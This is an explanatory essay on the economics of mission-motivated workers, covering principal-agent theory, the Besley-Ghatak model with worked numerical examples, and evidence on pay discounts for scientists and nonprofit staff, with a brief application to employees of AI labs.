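# Economics of motivated agents and mission matching in organizations, and what it predicts about AI lab staff

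## Why economists study workers who care about a mission

In economics, a motivated agent is a worker who gains something personally, apart from pay, when an employer's mission succeeds. An organization's mission consists of the features of its work that make people value its success for reasons other than money, including its cause, its methods and who runs it. Mission matching is the sorting of motivated agents into organizations whose missions they share. Economists began to build formal models of motivated agents around 2000, mostly with charities, schools, hospitals and government agencies in mind, to amend an older theory of employment that left missions out. The models predict that a well-matched worker accepts lower pay and needs smaller bonuses and less monitoring than one who works for the money.

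### The standard employment problem

An employer wants workers to put in effort but usually cannot see whether they do. A homeowner who hires a painter can inspect the finished wall but cannot tell whether the painter sanded it first. If sanding is tedious and the fee is the same either way, the painter has a reason to skip it. In economists' terms, the homeowner is the principal, who offers the contract, and the painter is the agent, who does the work.

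*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1993) sorts the remedies into three kinds. Formal incentives, such as piece rates, bonuses and stock options, tie pay to something measurable. Monitoring has a boss or a colleague watch the work. Career concerns motivate workers through the hope that good results now will bring a promotion or a better job offer later. Employers can also threaten dismissal, but the threat works only to the extent that the job is better than whatever the worker would do next.

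A worker's outside option is her next-best alternative to her current job. A nurse with a standing offer of $70,000 from a clinic across town will leave her job if the offer is worth more to her, counting pay and everything else she likes or dislikes about each job. Because people weigh more than pay, wages differ between jobs that need the same skill. A compensating differential is a pay difference that offsets how pleasant, unpleasant or meaningful a job is, such as the extra a warehouse pays for the night shift. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who observed that public hangmen earned more because the work was hateful. The economist Sherwin Rosen gave it its modern form in 1974 and 1986.

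Williams (2015), in *Equalizing wage differentials*, sets out Rosen's simplest case, in which equally capable workers choose between clean jobs and dirty ones. Suppose five workers would need at least $0, $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000 a year extra to work in a dusty plant. If firms have three dusty jobs to fill, the premium must reach $4,000 to attract the third worker. The first worker would have taken the job without a premium, so the whole $4,000 is what economists call a rent. The premium therefore measures the distaste of the last person hired, which may be far from the average worker's.

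The same arithmetic applies in reverse to jobs that people like. Suppose the five workers would give up $8,000, $6,000, $4,000, $2,000 and $0 to work for a cause. An employer with three openings and a single wage for everyone can pay up to $4,000 below the market. With five openings it must pay the market wage, although four of the five would still have taken a cut. So an organization that needs more staff than it can find among people who care about its cause pays everyone the market wage, and an outsider who looks only at wages would wrongly conclude that nobody there cares.

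Selection is the effect of an offer on who applies, who gets hired and who stays. A bakery that starts its shift at four in the morning ends up with early risers without changing anyone's habits. In Rosen's model, the workers who mind dust least end up in the firms where cleaning the air would be most expensive. Besley and Ghatak (2018) conclude in *Prosocial motivation and incentives*, a review of the field, that choosing the right people matters more when staff differ in how much they care about a cause.

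Compensating differentials are hard to find in data. The economist Charles Brown reviewed the early studies in 1980 and found some clear support but also many exceptions. The usual explanation, according to Williams, is that researchers cannot observe ability. Abler workers can command more, and they take part of it as better working conditions, so good pay and good conditions occur together and hide the trade-off between them. Sorkin, in *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference*, describes a rival explanation for pay gaps between firms, in which some workers are lucky enough to land at a high-paying firm and the extra money doesn't compensate them for anything. Both complications will apply to any organization that offers both high pay and a cause.

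### Where the standard picture fitted badly

Many employers don't tie pay to measured output, although that was the standard advice of principal-agent theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why these employers may be right. In their model, an agent divides limited attention among several tasks, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. This does little harm if the employer can reward the other tasks too, but a lot of harm if it cannot measure them.

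Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Scores measure basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or the ability to speak and write well, so a teacher who responds sensibly to the bonus will spend less time teaching those other skills. Some teachers cheat, as one in Greenville, South Carolina did in 1989 when she gave her geography students answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when a good measure of one task exists and the worker would respond strongly to it. Employers can instead restrict what else workers do during the day, which is one reason bureaucrats on fixed pay face tighter rules about personal business than salespeople on commission.

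That explains the flat wage, but not why workers who earn it would work hard at the parts of the job that nobody measures. Most jobs in nonprofits and public agencies have such parts.

The leading economic account of nonprofits came from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann in 1980, and it concerned customers. The law bars a nonprofit from distributing its surplus to the people who control it. Suppose good care in a nursing home costs $100 a day to provide and poor care $80, and the family cannot tell which their mother is getting. The owner of a for-profit home gains $20 a day by skimping. The manager of a nonprofit home cannot take the $20 as profit, so the family has some reason to trust the nonprofit. Economists call this the contract failure theory, and recent work has challenged it. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that nonprofit foundations also control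 breweries and car-parts makers, whose customers can judge the goods. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes the claim that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy.

Hansmann's theory dealt with a nonprofit's customers and left the behavior of its staff unexplained. Many nonprofits are neither slack nor wasteful, although standard theory predicts they should be both, because they have no shareholders to watch their managers and no shares to pay them with. In the 1990s Susan Rose-Ackerman, another scholar of nonprofits, suggested that founders with an ideology hire people who share it, and that those people need little monitoring. She wrote that professionals may also accept lower pay in return for greater certainty that their work serves the ends they care about. That assurance can later turn out to be worth less than it seemed.

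Government raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that business managers attend to the bottom line, or profit, whereas public managers attend to the "top line", the constraints that legislatures, courts and interest groups impose. Pay and profit could explain little of what Wilson saw inside agencies, while a sense of mission explained more. He defined a mission as a culture "widely shared and warmly endorsed by operators and managers alike", a definition that economists later adopted.

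Wilson thought a strong mission had a drawback, because an agency that has one neglects whatever falls outside it. He wrote that diplomats take little interest in embassy security and that fighter pilots look down on air transport. People strongly committed to a mission are committed to a particular version of the work, and they may resist a change that would serve the public better.

Tirole translated much of this into economics. Congress tells the Environmental Protection Agency to curb pollution at reasonable cost, but nobody has decided how many dollars a given cut in pollution is worth, so nobody can write the bonus formula. The tax service has no domestic rival to compare it with. Voters disagree about what they want and change their minds. For these reasons, Tirole expected formal incentives in government to be weak and career concerns to do more to motivate officials.

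Tirole and Mathias Dewatripont showed that career concerns can make employers' beliefs about a worker's goals self-fulfilling when results depend on ability multiplied by effort. If employers believe that a government lawyer is trying to win as many cases as possible, they will judge the lawyer's talent by cases won, so the lawyer will try to win cases. If they believe that the lawyer cares about whether the cases make economic sense, they will judge talent by that, and the lawyer will attend to it. If they believe that nobody is trying at a given task, they learn nothing about talent from the results, so nobody tries. An agency can therefore settle on any of several missions, including poor ones, and a forceful leader can move it to one of them. Tirole's examples are J. Edgar Hoover at the FBI and Gifford Pinchot, who from 1898 turned the federal forestry bureau from studying forests to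 managing them. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) added that incentives are weaker when an agency has several missions, and weaker still when outsiders cannot tell which one it is pursuing.

The officials in these models follow the mission because they benefit from a reputation for doing so, not because they care about forests. Tirole agreed that public employees were on average more socially motivated than others, but he wanted to derive the peculiarities of government from the same first principles as those of firms, without assuming that government employees were a different sort of person. His approach offers a rival explanation for why people stand up loudly for a mission. They may be devoted to it, or they may be building a reputation with employers and colleagues who value it, and often they will be doing both.

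The models of motivated agents dropped that restraint and allowed workers to care about a mission. In *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, Ghatak (2026) recalls how he and Timothy Besley came to the subject at the London School of Economics in the late 1990s. Nongovernmental organizations were becoming more prominent, especially in developing countries, but contract theory had little to offer them. Its usual recommendation was to give workers a share of the profits and monitor them closely, which is not much use when output is hard to measure and both sides want something besides money and may disagree about what. Psychologists, notably Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, were also questioning whether financial rewards strengthened motivation. Besley and Ghatak published a first paper in 2001, on who should own a project that benefits the public, and their model of motivated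 workers in 2005.

### Discipline and steering

Some workers accept lower pay for the sake of a mission, and economists have drawn opposite conclusions about whether this gives power to the worker or the employer.

Besley and Ghatak point out in *Incentives, Choice, and Accountability in the Provision of Public Services* (2003) that if teachers work hard because they believe in a school's way of teaching, a head who abandons it loses some of that effort. They concluded that mission-driven organizations are conservative and slow to change because of the people they attract. Here, "discipline" means that staff change what leaders choose, because the leaders expect lost effort, departures, higher pay demands or public criticism if they choose otherwise. Hwang and Lund go further and treat employees as enforcers of the mission, who do for a nonprofit some of the work that shareholders do for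 a company. They concede that enforcement by staff can also do damage.

The other lesson concerns the worker's outside option. Ghatak shows that when the employer need only match that option, the employer can cut the bonus by a dollar for each dollar the worker values the mission. He says the bonus "taxes away" the worker's motivation. An employer who can pay devoted workers less may also be able to benefit from their devotion in other ways, such as longer hours or acquiescence in decisions that staff would once have opposed. Steering means that leaders change course and staff go along without the leaders having to give up much.

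Which of the two prevails depends partly on pay, and in a way that is easy to get backwards. Return to the nurse with the $70,000 offer, and say that she works at a hospice whose mission is worth $15,000 a year to her. If the hospice pays her $55,000, she is on the edge of leaving. Any drift in the mission pushes her out unless her pay goes up, so the directors feel the cost at once. If the hospice pays her $70,000, they could abandon half of what she cares about and she would still be better off staying. The low wage that looks like exploitation leaves the directors little room to drift, and the generous one gives them plenty. (She might still work less hard in either case, or complain to a newspaper.)

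Staff can protest without disciplining their leaders. Hwang and Lund recount that in 2018 more than 450 Amazon employees signed a letter demanding that the company stop selling facial recognition software to the police, and that Amazon refused. Silence is also hard to interpret, because staff may have gone along with a change, or leaders may have foreseen the trouble and never proposed it. The informative cases are those in which leaders changed course, or tried to, and staff had to respond.

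Even then it matters what the staff were attached to. The economists' definition of a mission covers the cause, the organization and its leader. This broad definition is convenient in a model, but it doesn't help explain a dispute in which the three conflict. Consider a school that teaches poor children by an unusual method under a celebrated head. A teacher attached to the method will object if the head drops it, and may leave for another school that still uses it. A teacher loyal to the school itself, including its name and colleagues, will probably stay through the change and defend the school to outsiders. A teacher devoted to the head will accept the new method if the head recommends it, and will leave too if the governors intervene and the head goes. All three would call themselves committed to the mission, and they might behave identically before the dispute.

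Staff have a reason to hold leaders to the mission only if they are attached to the mission itself. Attachment to the organization or to the leader can work in the leaders' favor, and employers can cultivate it to some extent. Hwang and Lund cite the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argued that organizations can shape how workers see themselves and so spend less on wages and supervision.

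AI companies are an unusual test of these ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded with a stated mission of developing AI safely for humanity's benefit, and both have used it to recruit, but their staff are now very highly paid. Like the nurse on $70,000, many of them may well believe in the cause and have a lot to lose by leaving over it.

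## The Besley and Ghatak model, with a worked example

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models mission-driven work with one employer, one worker and one project that either succeeds or fails. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, both in the same units as money, and failure is worth nothing to either. For an ordinary company π is profit, but for the head of a school it may include her satisfaction when the pupils do well. θ excludes any money the worker receives, and it depends on who the employer is. A teacher who wants a religious curriculum has a high θ at a religious school and a lower one at a secular school, while a teacher who works only for the salary has a θ of zero at both.

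The worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, and the project succeeds with probability e. Effort costs the worker e²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Raising e from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.005, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 0.085. The employer sees whether the project succeeded but not how hard the worker tried, so she can offer a fixed wage w and a bonus b for success but cannot pay for effort directly.

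### How the employer sets the bonus

The worker expects to end up with w + e(b + θ) − e²/2. A little more effort improves the chance of gaining b + θ and costs e at the margin, so the worker stops where the two are equal:

e = b + θ

In this model, a dollar of motivation (θ) increases effort exactly as much as a dollar of bonus, but the employer pays only for the bonus.

If the employer and worker could write effort into the contract, they would choose e = π + θ, the combined value of success to both of them. To get that much effort through a bonus, the employer would have to set b = π and hand over everything she gains from success. A rich worker could pay her in advance for such a deal and in effect buy the project. Besley and Ghatak rule this out by assuming that the worker has no savings and that the employer must pay at least a minimum wage whether or not the project succeeds. The employer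 could get the ideal effort from any worker if there were no such minimum, but because there is one, every bonus that raises effort also gives money away to the worker.

The worker doesn't mind risk, so the employer keeps the fixed wage at the floor and does the rest with the bonus. Her expected payoff is (π − b)(b + θ) − w. If she raises the bonus slightly, success becomes more likely, which is worth π − b to her, but she also pays the larger bonus in all the cases where the project would have succeeded anyway, which costs her b + θ. The two balance at b = (π − θ)/2. What she does in practice depends on how much each side cares and on the worker's alternatives:

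- **No bonus.** If the worker values success at least as much as the employer does and has poor alternatives, the formula gives zero or less. The employer pays only the floor wage, and effort is θ.
- **Half the gap.** If the employer values success more and the worker has poor alternatives, the bonus is (π − θ)/2 and effort is (π + θ)/2, half the ideal.
- **The market rate less θ.** If the worker's outside option, u, is good enough that she would turn those terms down, the employer raises the bonus until she accepts. The worker's payoff is w + (b + θ)²/2, and setting it equal to u gives b = √(2(u − w)) − θ.

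When the outside option sets the pay, effort is √(2(u − w)), which does not depend on θ. Motivation then affects how much the employer has to pay, but not how hard agents work.

### An illustration in numbers

The following figures are illustrative. The wage floor is zero, and a school values success at π = 0.6. A matched teacher has θ = 0.3 and a mismatched one has θ = 0.1. A value of 0.1 can stand for $10,000.

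| | Matched (θ = 0.3) | Mismatched (θ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor outside option** | | |
| Bonus | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Effort | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| School's payoff | 0.203 | 0.123 |
| Teacher's payoff | 0.101 | 0.061 |
| **Outside option of 0.125** | | |
| Bonus | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Effort | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| School's payoff | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Teacher's payoff | 0.125 | 0.125 |

When teachers have poor outside options, the school offers the matched teacher a smaller bonus than the mismatched one and gets more work from her. The matched teacher earns less money, but her payoff is higher because she also cares about the result.

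If both teachers instead have an outside option worth 0.125, neither would accept the old terms, so the school has to improve them. Both teachers then give effort of 0.5. The mismatched teacher needs a bonus of 0.4 to stay, and the matched one needs only 0.2. Both get a payoff of exactly 0.125, so the matched teacher is no better off for caring more about the pupils. The school gets the whole value of her extra motivation. Its payoff is 0.1 higher with her than with her colleague, which is the difference in θ (0.2) multiplied by the probability of success (0.5).

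Better alternatives thus raise the matched teacher's payoff but remove her advantage over a colleague who cares less. The school's payoff from the matched teacher falls only from 0.203 to 0.200, because the larger bonus also increases her effort, while its payoff from the mismatched teacher falls by almost a fifth.

### Why larger bonuses go with less effort

Among schools like these, whose teachers have poor outside options, the ones paying the largest bonuses get the least effort. This pattern comes entirely from selection, because schools with well-matched staff need smaller bonuses and get more effort anyway. In the model, a larger bonus always makes a given teacher work harder. If the school raised the matched teacher's bonus from 0.15 to 0.20, her effort would rise from 0.45 to 0.50. Where the outside option sets everyone's pay, effort is the same at every school, and the correlation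 between bonuses and effort is zero.

Besley and Ghatak (2014), in *Solving Agency Problems*, describe incentive pay in such cases as a symptom of a worker who lacks enough motivation of her own. They also review evidence that bonuses work when the workplace is held constant. The economist Edward Lazear found that effort rose by 44% when a large auto glass company moved from fixed wages to piece rates, and that about half of the rise came from a change in who worked there. A study of Nigerian public projects by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger is closer to the comparison across organizations. Project completion was 14% higher where managers gave officials one standard deviation more autonomy, and 12% lower where they relied one standard deviation more on performance-based management. The model predicts this pattern, but the figures are associations, and weak agencies may adopt performance schemes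 because they are already failing.

Studies of hospitals that Besley and Ghatak cite give the model some further support. They found that for-profit hospitals paid managers larger performance bonuses, relative to salary, than nonprofit hospitals did. The economists Jeffrey Ballou and Burton Weisbrod, who wrote one of the studies, pointed out that compensating differentials could explain the difference in pay levels but not the difference in the strength of incentives. In the model, the same θ that makes a manager willing to work for less also reduces the need for a bonus.

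### Who ends up working for whom

Besley and Ghatak next let employers and workers choose each other, instead of assigning each employer a worker. Their economy has profit-seeking firms, workers who care only about money, and two kinds of mission employer, each with workers who prefer its mission. A set of matches is stable if no employer and worker would both gain by leaving their partners for each other.

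Suppose a religious school has hired a teacher who prefers a secular curriculum, and a secular school has hired one who prefers a religious curriculum. With poor outside options, each school's payoff is 0.123 and each teacher's is 0.061. If the religious school and the teacher who prefers a religious curriculum pair up, their payoffs rise to 0.203 and 0.101. The other two can also do better by pairing up. The mismatch therefore cannot last if schools and teachers know each other's preferences and can move freely. Besley and Ghatak proved that in every stable arrangement mission employers hire workers who share their mission and profit-seeking firms hire those who work for money. A motivated worker's θ has no value at a profit-seeking firm, so a mission employer can always outbid the firm for her.

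In this model, bad matches are wasteful and competition removes them. This result depends on missions differing in kind but being equally good at inspiring people. If instead some teachers are keen wherever they work and some heads are keen whoever they hire, the keen teachers end up with the keen heads, and the remaining schools get the remaining teachers.

The pay of mission workers also depends on how productive the profit sector is. At full employment, profit-seeking firms bid against each other until workers receive the whole value of what they produce. If a project in the profit sector is worth 0.5, the worker there gets a bonus of 0.5, gives effort of 0.5 and ends up with 0.125, which is the outside option in the table. If projects there were worth 0.45 or less, the profit sector would have no effect on the matched teacher's contract.

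If the project's value in the profit sector rises to 0.7, mission employers must raise pay too. The matched teacher's bonus goes up to 0.4 and the school's payoff falls to 0.14. The mismatched teacher would now need a bonus of 0.6, which is the school's entire gain from success, so the school's payoff from hiring her falls to zero. A rich profit sector therefore raises pay at mission organizations and leaves them less able to afford people who don't share the mission. High pay at such an organization is consistent with devoted staff. Their devotion shows in how much less they earn than the profit sector would pay them, and in this example that gap stays at 0.3 however high both go.

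Unemployment removes the link, because if the alternative to a school job is no job, the banks' productivity does not affect the school. Besley and Ghatak use this to interpret British public-sector reform. They argue that Margaret Thatcher's attempts to change the civil service's mission in the 1980s lowered motivation, but unemployment was high, so public employers had little need to change how they paid people. When full employment returned in the 1990s and private wages rose, the government became interested in performance pay. Besley and Ghatak give a similar account of American nonprofit hospitals, which tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance as managed care spread and competition increased. Both accounts fit the model, but Besley and Ghatak do not test it against other explanations, such as a change in political fashion.

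### When success is hard to measure

The basic model assumes that everyone can tell whether the project succeeded, which is seldom true of a school or a hospital. Ghatak gives an extension, from the review he wrote with Besley, in which the employer sees only a signal that is right with probability q. The worker now sometimes misses a bonus she has earned and sometimes gets one for a failure. If she succeeds she receives the bonus with probability q, and if she fails she receives it with probability 1 − q. Success therefore improves her chance of the bonus by only 2q − 1, and her effort becomes:

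e = b(2q − 1) + θ

With a perfect signal, q is 1 and the formula reduces to the original. If the signal is no better than a coin toss, q is 0.5 and the bonus has no effect, because the worker is as likely to get it after failing as after succeeding. The θ term doesn't depend on q, because the worker cares about the real result, not the signal.

In the illustration with poor outside options, a signal that is right 90% of the time lowers the school's best bonuses to about 0.11 for the matched teacher and 0.23 for the mismatched one, and their efforts to 0.39 and 0.29. At 75% accuracy, the school does best paying neither a bonus, because it would reward too many failures. Each teacher's effort then equals θ, which is 0.3 for the matched teacher and 0.1 for the mismatched one. The matched teacher therefore works three times as hard as the mismatched one, compared with less than a third harder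 under perfect measurement.

Ghatak also lets the worker divide effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. If effort on one doesn't make the other more tiring, the worker's effort on the unmeasured task equals θ regardless of the bonus. So on a flat wage, only teachers with a positive θ will put effort into something as hard to test as curiosity. If the two tasks compete for the worker's energy, Holmstrom and Milgrom's objection to bonuses applies even to a motivated worker.

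This also means an employer that cannot measure results loses the most if θ falls, because it has no other way to get the work done.

### When the leader changes the mission

A new mission can change both π, the value of success to the leader, and θ, how much the staff care about success. When the bonus is half the gap between π and θ, the leader's payoff is ¼(π + θ)², less the wage floor. When the outside option sets the pay, the formula is different, but her payoff still rises with π + θ. In both cases, a leader who considers only her own payoff will adopt a new mission only if it raises π + θ, so any fall in θ must be outweighed by a larger rise in π.

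In the school with the matched teacher, π is 0.6 and θ is 0.3, for a sum of 0.9. The head is considering a change that would raise π by 0.1, such as a curriculum that attracts richer parents. If the teacher dislikes it enough for θ to fall by 0.15, the sum drops to 0.85 and the head's payoff falls from 0.203 to 0.181, so she rejects the change, although she would have made it on financial grounds alone. If θ falls by only 0.05, the sum rises to 0.95 and her payoff to 0.226, so she makes the change even though the teacher objects. She would decide the same way with the outside option at 0.125, where her payoff would be 0.200 without the change, 0.175 if θ fell by 0.15, and 0.225 if it fell by 0.05.

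A profit-seeking firm whose workers have no θ would adopt both versions. This difference is why Besley and Ghatak consider mission-driven organizations slow to change. Reformers usually judge an innovation by financial accounts, which show the change in π but not the change in θ.

Self-interest limits how far the head changes the mission. When θ falls, she must either accept less effort or pay a bigger bonus, and both cost her money. Under the change she adopts, the teacher's bonus rises from 0.15 to 0.225 and the teacher's payoff rises from 0.101 to 0.113, so the teacher is better off overall despite liking the job less. Where the outside option sets the pay, the teacher's bonus rises by exactly the 0.05 lost in θ, and the teacher is neither better nor worse off. These results depend on the head adjusting the pay when she changes the mission. If she leaves the bonus at 0.15, she still gains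 from the milder change, but the teacher's payoff drops to 0.08.

The rule about the sum fails when the worker gets no bonus, because the leader's payoff is then the product πθ minus the wage floor. Consider a charity whose director values success at 0.2, while a devoted worker with few alternatives values it at 0.5. The director's payoff is 0.100. A change that raises π to 0.3 and lowers θ to 0.35 reduces the sum from 0.70 to 0.65, but the director makes it because her payoff rises to 0.105. The worker's payoff falls by about half, from 0.125 to 0.061. The director pays no bonus before or after the change, because the worker values success more than she does in both cases. In this model, the least protected staff are those who care more about the mission than their leader does and have few alternatives.

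The restraint on leaders can also weaken over time. Besley and Ghatak consider a public agency whose political leaders change after an election. Until the staff turn over, the new leaders work with people who preferred the old mission. In the illustration, θ falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the agency's payoff falls from 0.203 to 0.123. As the leaders replace departing staff with people who like the new mission, the payoff returns to 0.203. Besley and Ghatak quote James Q. Wilson's advice that a reformer should bring in professionals whose values suit the change. A leader who can hire quickly, or wait, bears the loss from an unpopular change only during the transition.

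### Whether a leader can promise a mission

The leader might also settle the mission in advance. Besley and Ghatak represent a mission as a point between 0 and 1, such as where a school's curriculum falls between wholly secular and strongly religious. They assume that each side loses half the squared distance between the actual curriculum and its own ideal. Suppose the head's ideal is 0.8 and the teacher's is 0.2, and that success under their own ideal is worth 0.6 to the head and 0.3 to the teacher.

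If they can write the curriculum into the contract, the head does best by choosing the midpoint, 0.5. This lowers her π slightly, to 0.555, but the teacher's θ is 0.255, so a bonus of 0.15 is enough to get effort of 0.405. The head's payoff is 0.164. If they cannot, the head picks her own ideal curriculum after hiring the teacher. The teacher's θ is then only 0.12, and the head has to pay a bonus of 0.24 to get effort of 0.36. Her payoff is 0.130. The head is worse off when she cannot make a binding promise, because the teacher foresees her choice and works less.

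The threat of lost effort restrains a leader only if staff learn of a change while they can still withhold effort. The head has no reason to hold back if the teacher has already done the work, or learns of the curriculum too late to respond. If the teacher could see the choice and then reduce effort, the head would compromise without any contract, because with the bonus already fixed at 0.24, moving the curriculum from 0.8 to 0.7 would raise her payoff from 0.130 to 0.147.

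The head also does better with a teacher who shares her ideal than by compromising with one who doesn't. If the teacher's ideal were 0.8, like hers, θ would be 0.3, effort 0.45 and the head's payoff 0.203. For the same reason, Besley and Ghatak expect teachers to put in more effort at schools that choose their own curriculum than at schools where a government has imposed a single curriculum halfway between the two camps. They suggest that nonprofit status, a board of trustees or some staff control over the mission might substitute for the missing contract, an idea that later work on mission integrity developed.

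Cassar (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Endogenous Project Mission*, studied the negotiable mission more fully. Her model has no bonus, so the employer can motivate the worker only through the mission. When the employer cannot contract on effort, she moves the mission toward the worker's ideal to get more effort. When the employer cannot tell how much the worker cares, she moves the mission back toward her own ideal. A very keen worker has a reason to pretend to be lukewarm, since lukewarm workers get better financial terms. The employer discourages this by giving lukewarm workers a mission that a keen worker would dislike. Cassar's model therefore predicts that staff have most influence over the mission where output is hard to specify and their devotion is obvious.

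### What the model leaves out

Besley and Ghatak assume that employers know what each worker cares about, and that workers know which employers are sincere about their mission. The second assumption is more doubtful for an organization that advertises its mission. Thakor (2026) drops it in *Organizational Higher Purpose, Employee Effort and Firm Financial Performance*. In his model, all workers care about a purpose but only some owners do, and workers may be unable to tell which owners do. A worker's effort makes the firm more likely to find a good project, and an owner who cares enough about the purpose will fund some projects that are expected to lose money.

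If both kinds of owner offer the same pay, workers put in the same effort for each, and the profit-seeking owner always makes more money because she never funds projects that lose money. Her staff work harder because they hope she shares their purpose. If the pay offers reveal which kind each owner is, an owner with a genuine purpose can make more money than a profit-seeking one, provided she doesn't care so much that she funds too many bad projects. Thakor also found that when the stigma of lacking a purpose is strong enough, profit-seeking owners will spend money to hide that they lack one. In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers would recognize such an owner at once, and their θ would be zero.

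All workers in the 2005 model are also equally able, so an employer has no reason to prefer anything but a good match. An experiment at McMaster University in Canada suggests how much this leaves out. Leal (2025), in *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents*, had 96 participants act as managers and value 20 others as workers. The managers knew how many sums each worker had solved and how many of ten tokens each had been willing to share with a stranger. Even for a job in which workers could profit by shirking, one more correct sum raised a worker's value to managers about three times as much as one more token. Managers who ranked in the top third for generosity themselves put 76% more value on generosity than the rest did. Like does seem to look for like, then, but most employers will give up some motivation for skill. (Sharing tokens with a stranger is of course a rough stand-in for caring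 about an employer's mission.)

The model also takes motivation as given, so how much someone cares about the work doesn't fall when they receive a bonus or rise after a good year. In later models, motivation can change over time, or employers can invest in it.

The model gives the employer only one worker, which is perhaps its most serious limitation when applied to a dispute over a mission. If she dislikes a change, she can only work less hard or leave. She cannot sign a petition, talk to a journalist or persuade a colleague to go with her. The model also leaves out disagreement among staff, although in a real organization a change that lowers θ for some people will often raise it for others. A leader with many workers could gain from a change that half of them hate, if the other half like it enough or if those who hate it are easy to replace. But staff who act together can also harm a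 leader in ways that the equation e = b + θ does not include.

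## Whether people accept lower pay for a mission: scientists, nonprofits and job offers

Besley and Ghatak's model implies that a worker will accept lower pay from an employer whose mission she shares than from one whose mission means nothing to her. The ideal test would compare what two such employers would pay the same person for the same work. Wage records rarely allow this, because most people hold one job at a time, and people who choose to work for a charity differ from those who choose a bank. The economist Scott Stern found a labor market where he could make the comparison directly.

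### Several offers to the same scientist

Many biologists finishing a first postdoctoral post, the temporary research job that follows a PhD, receive several offers of longer-term work before they accept one. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, used these offers to study how much pay scientists give up to work for employers that let them publish their discoveries instead of keeping them secret. He compared offers made to the same biologist, so if the employers that allow publishing offer less, differences in ability between biologists cannot be the reason. AI researchers face similar choices, which makes this the closest parallel to them in the research on pay.

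Comparing offers made to the same person matters because ability can affect where scientists apply. Suppose open employers offer every biologist $10,000 less than secretive ones do. The most able scientists gain the most from publishing, so the more able of two biologists applies mainly to open employers.

| | Offers from open employers | Offers from secretive employers |
|---|---|---|
| Abler biologist | $110,000 and $110,000 | $120,000 |
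| Other biologist | $70,000 | $80,000 and $80,000 |
| Average offer | $96,667 | $93,333 |

Open employers pay about $3,300 more on average, but $10,000 less within each row. Economists make the row-by-row comparison with fixed effects, which give each person a separate baseline salary, so the estimate uses only the differences between that person's own offers.

Stern's survey gave him data on 164 job offers to 66 biologists, most of whom had between two and four offers. He recorded the salary, whether the employer permitted publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue their postdoctoral research. When he compared offers across people, the more scientific employers did not appear to pay less. But when he compared offers to the same person, salaries were roughly 20 to 25% lower at employers that permitted publication. The difference remained when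 he excluded university jobs.

His model suggests that the discount understates what scientists would give up, because an employer may also profit from open science if it makes research more productive, and may share the gain with its staff. Suppose a biologist would give up $15,000 to publish, and her publishing is worth $20,000 to the company, which passes a quarter of that on to her. Her offer is $15,000 lower because she values publishing and $5,000 higher because the company shares its gain, so an economist sees a discount of only $10,000.

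The sample of sixty-six people is small, and the method works only if the offers are equally serious. If open employers tended to make low offers to candidates they didn't expect to hire, the lower pay would look like a taste for science. Stern found that accepted and rejected offers were comparable, and that biologists with one offer resembled those with several. But fixed effects remove only differences between people. An open employer may also have better colleagues or a nicer location, and Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, asks how well Stern's controls for the type of job account for such differences.

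It is also unclear why the biologists accepted lower pay. Publications help a scientist get her next job, so a lower salary now may be an investment in a higher one later. *The Price of Silence*, a study of scientists' trade-offs between publishing and pay, found that some scientists valued publishing mainly for their careers, while others valued it as a way to advance knowledge. The first group needed a smaller pay premium to give it up.

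Even a scientist who publishes for love of knowledge may not care whether her employer succeeds. Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein built on Stern's result with a model in which scientists value control over their own work. In Williams's account of it, a company can order its scientists to use the most profitable method, while a university lets them choose. If a scientist expects to dislike the company's method 40% of the time, and would pay $25,000 to avoid it, she will ask the company for an extra $10,000. She would accept less pay at the university because she can choose her method there, even if she didn't care about the university's cause.

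### The nonprofit wage gap

There is much more data on nonprofits, but the comparison is less exact. Preston (1989), in *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World*, compared white-collar workers in two national data sets. Managers and professionals earned about 20% less in nonprofits, and clerical and sales workers about 5% less. She suggested that workers accept lower pay for the chance to benefit society, which economists call a labor donation. Leete (2001), in *Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential*, examined 4.1 million private-sector employees in the 1990 census and found that, across the whole economy, nonprofit staff earned the same as for-profit staff or slightly more. She also found significant gaps within particular occupations and industries.

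Nonprofits can pay less than companies for every job and still have higher average pay if more of their staff are in well-paid jobs. Suppose nonprofits pay 5% less for each job, so that professionals earn $95,000 instead of $100,000 and clerks $47,500 instead of $50,000. If professionals make up four-fifths of nonprofit staff but only a fifth of company staff, the average nonprofit worker earns $85,500 and the average company worker $60,000. US data show a milder version of this. According to *Nonprofit earnings and sectoral employment in the United States since 1994* (2024), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics article, nonprofit workers earned 5 to 13% more per hour than for-profit workers between 1994 and 2022, but 4 to 7% less after controls for workers' characteristics.

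Unobserved differences in ability can also make a charity seem to pay less than a company would when it doesn't. If a charity pays its staff $57,000, which is what companies would pay them, and a company pays abler people $60,000, the charity appears to pay 5% less to anyone who can't observe the difference in ability.

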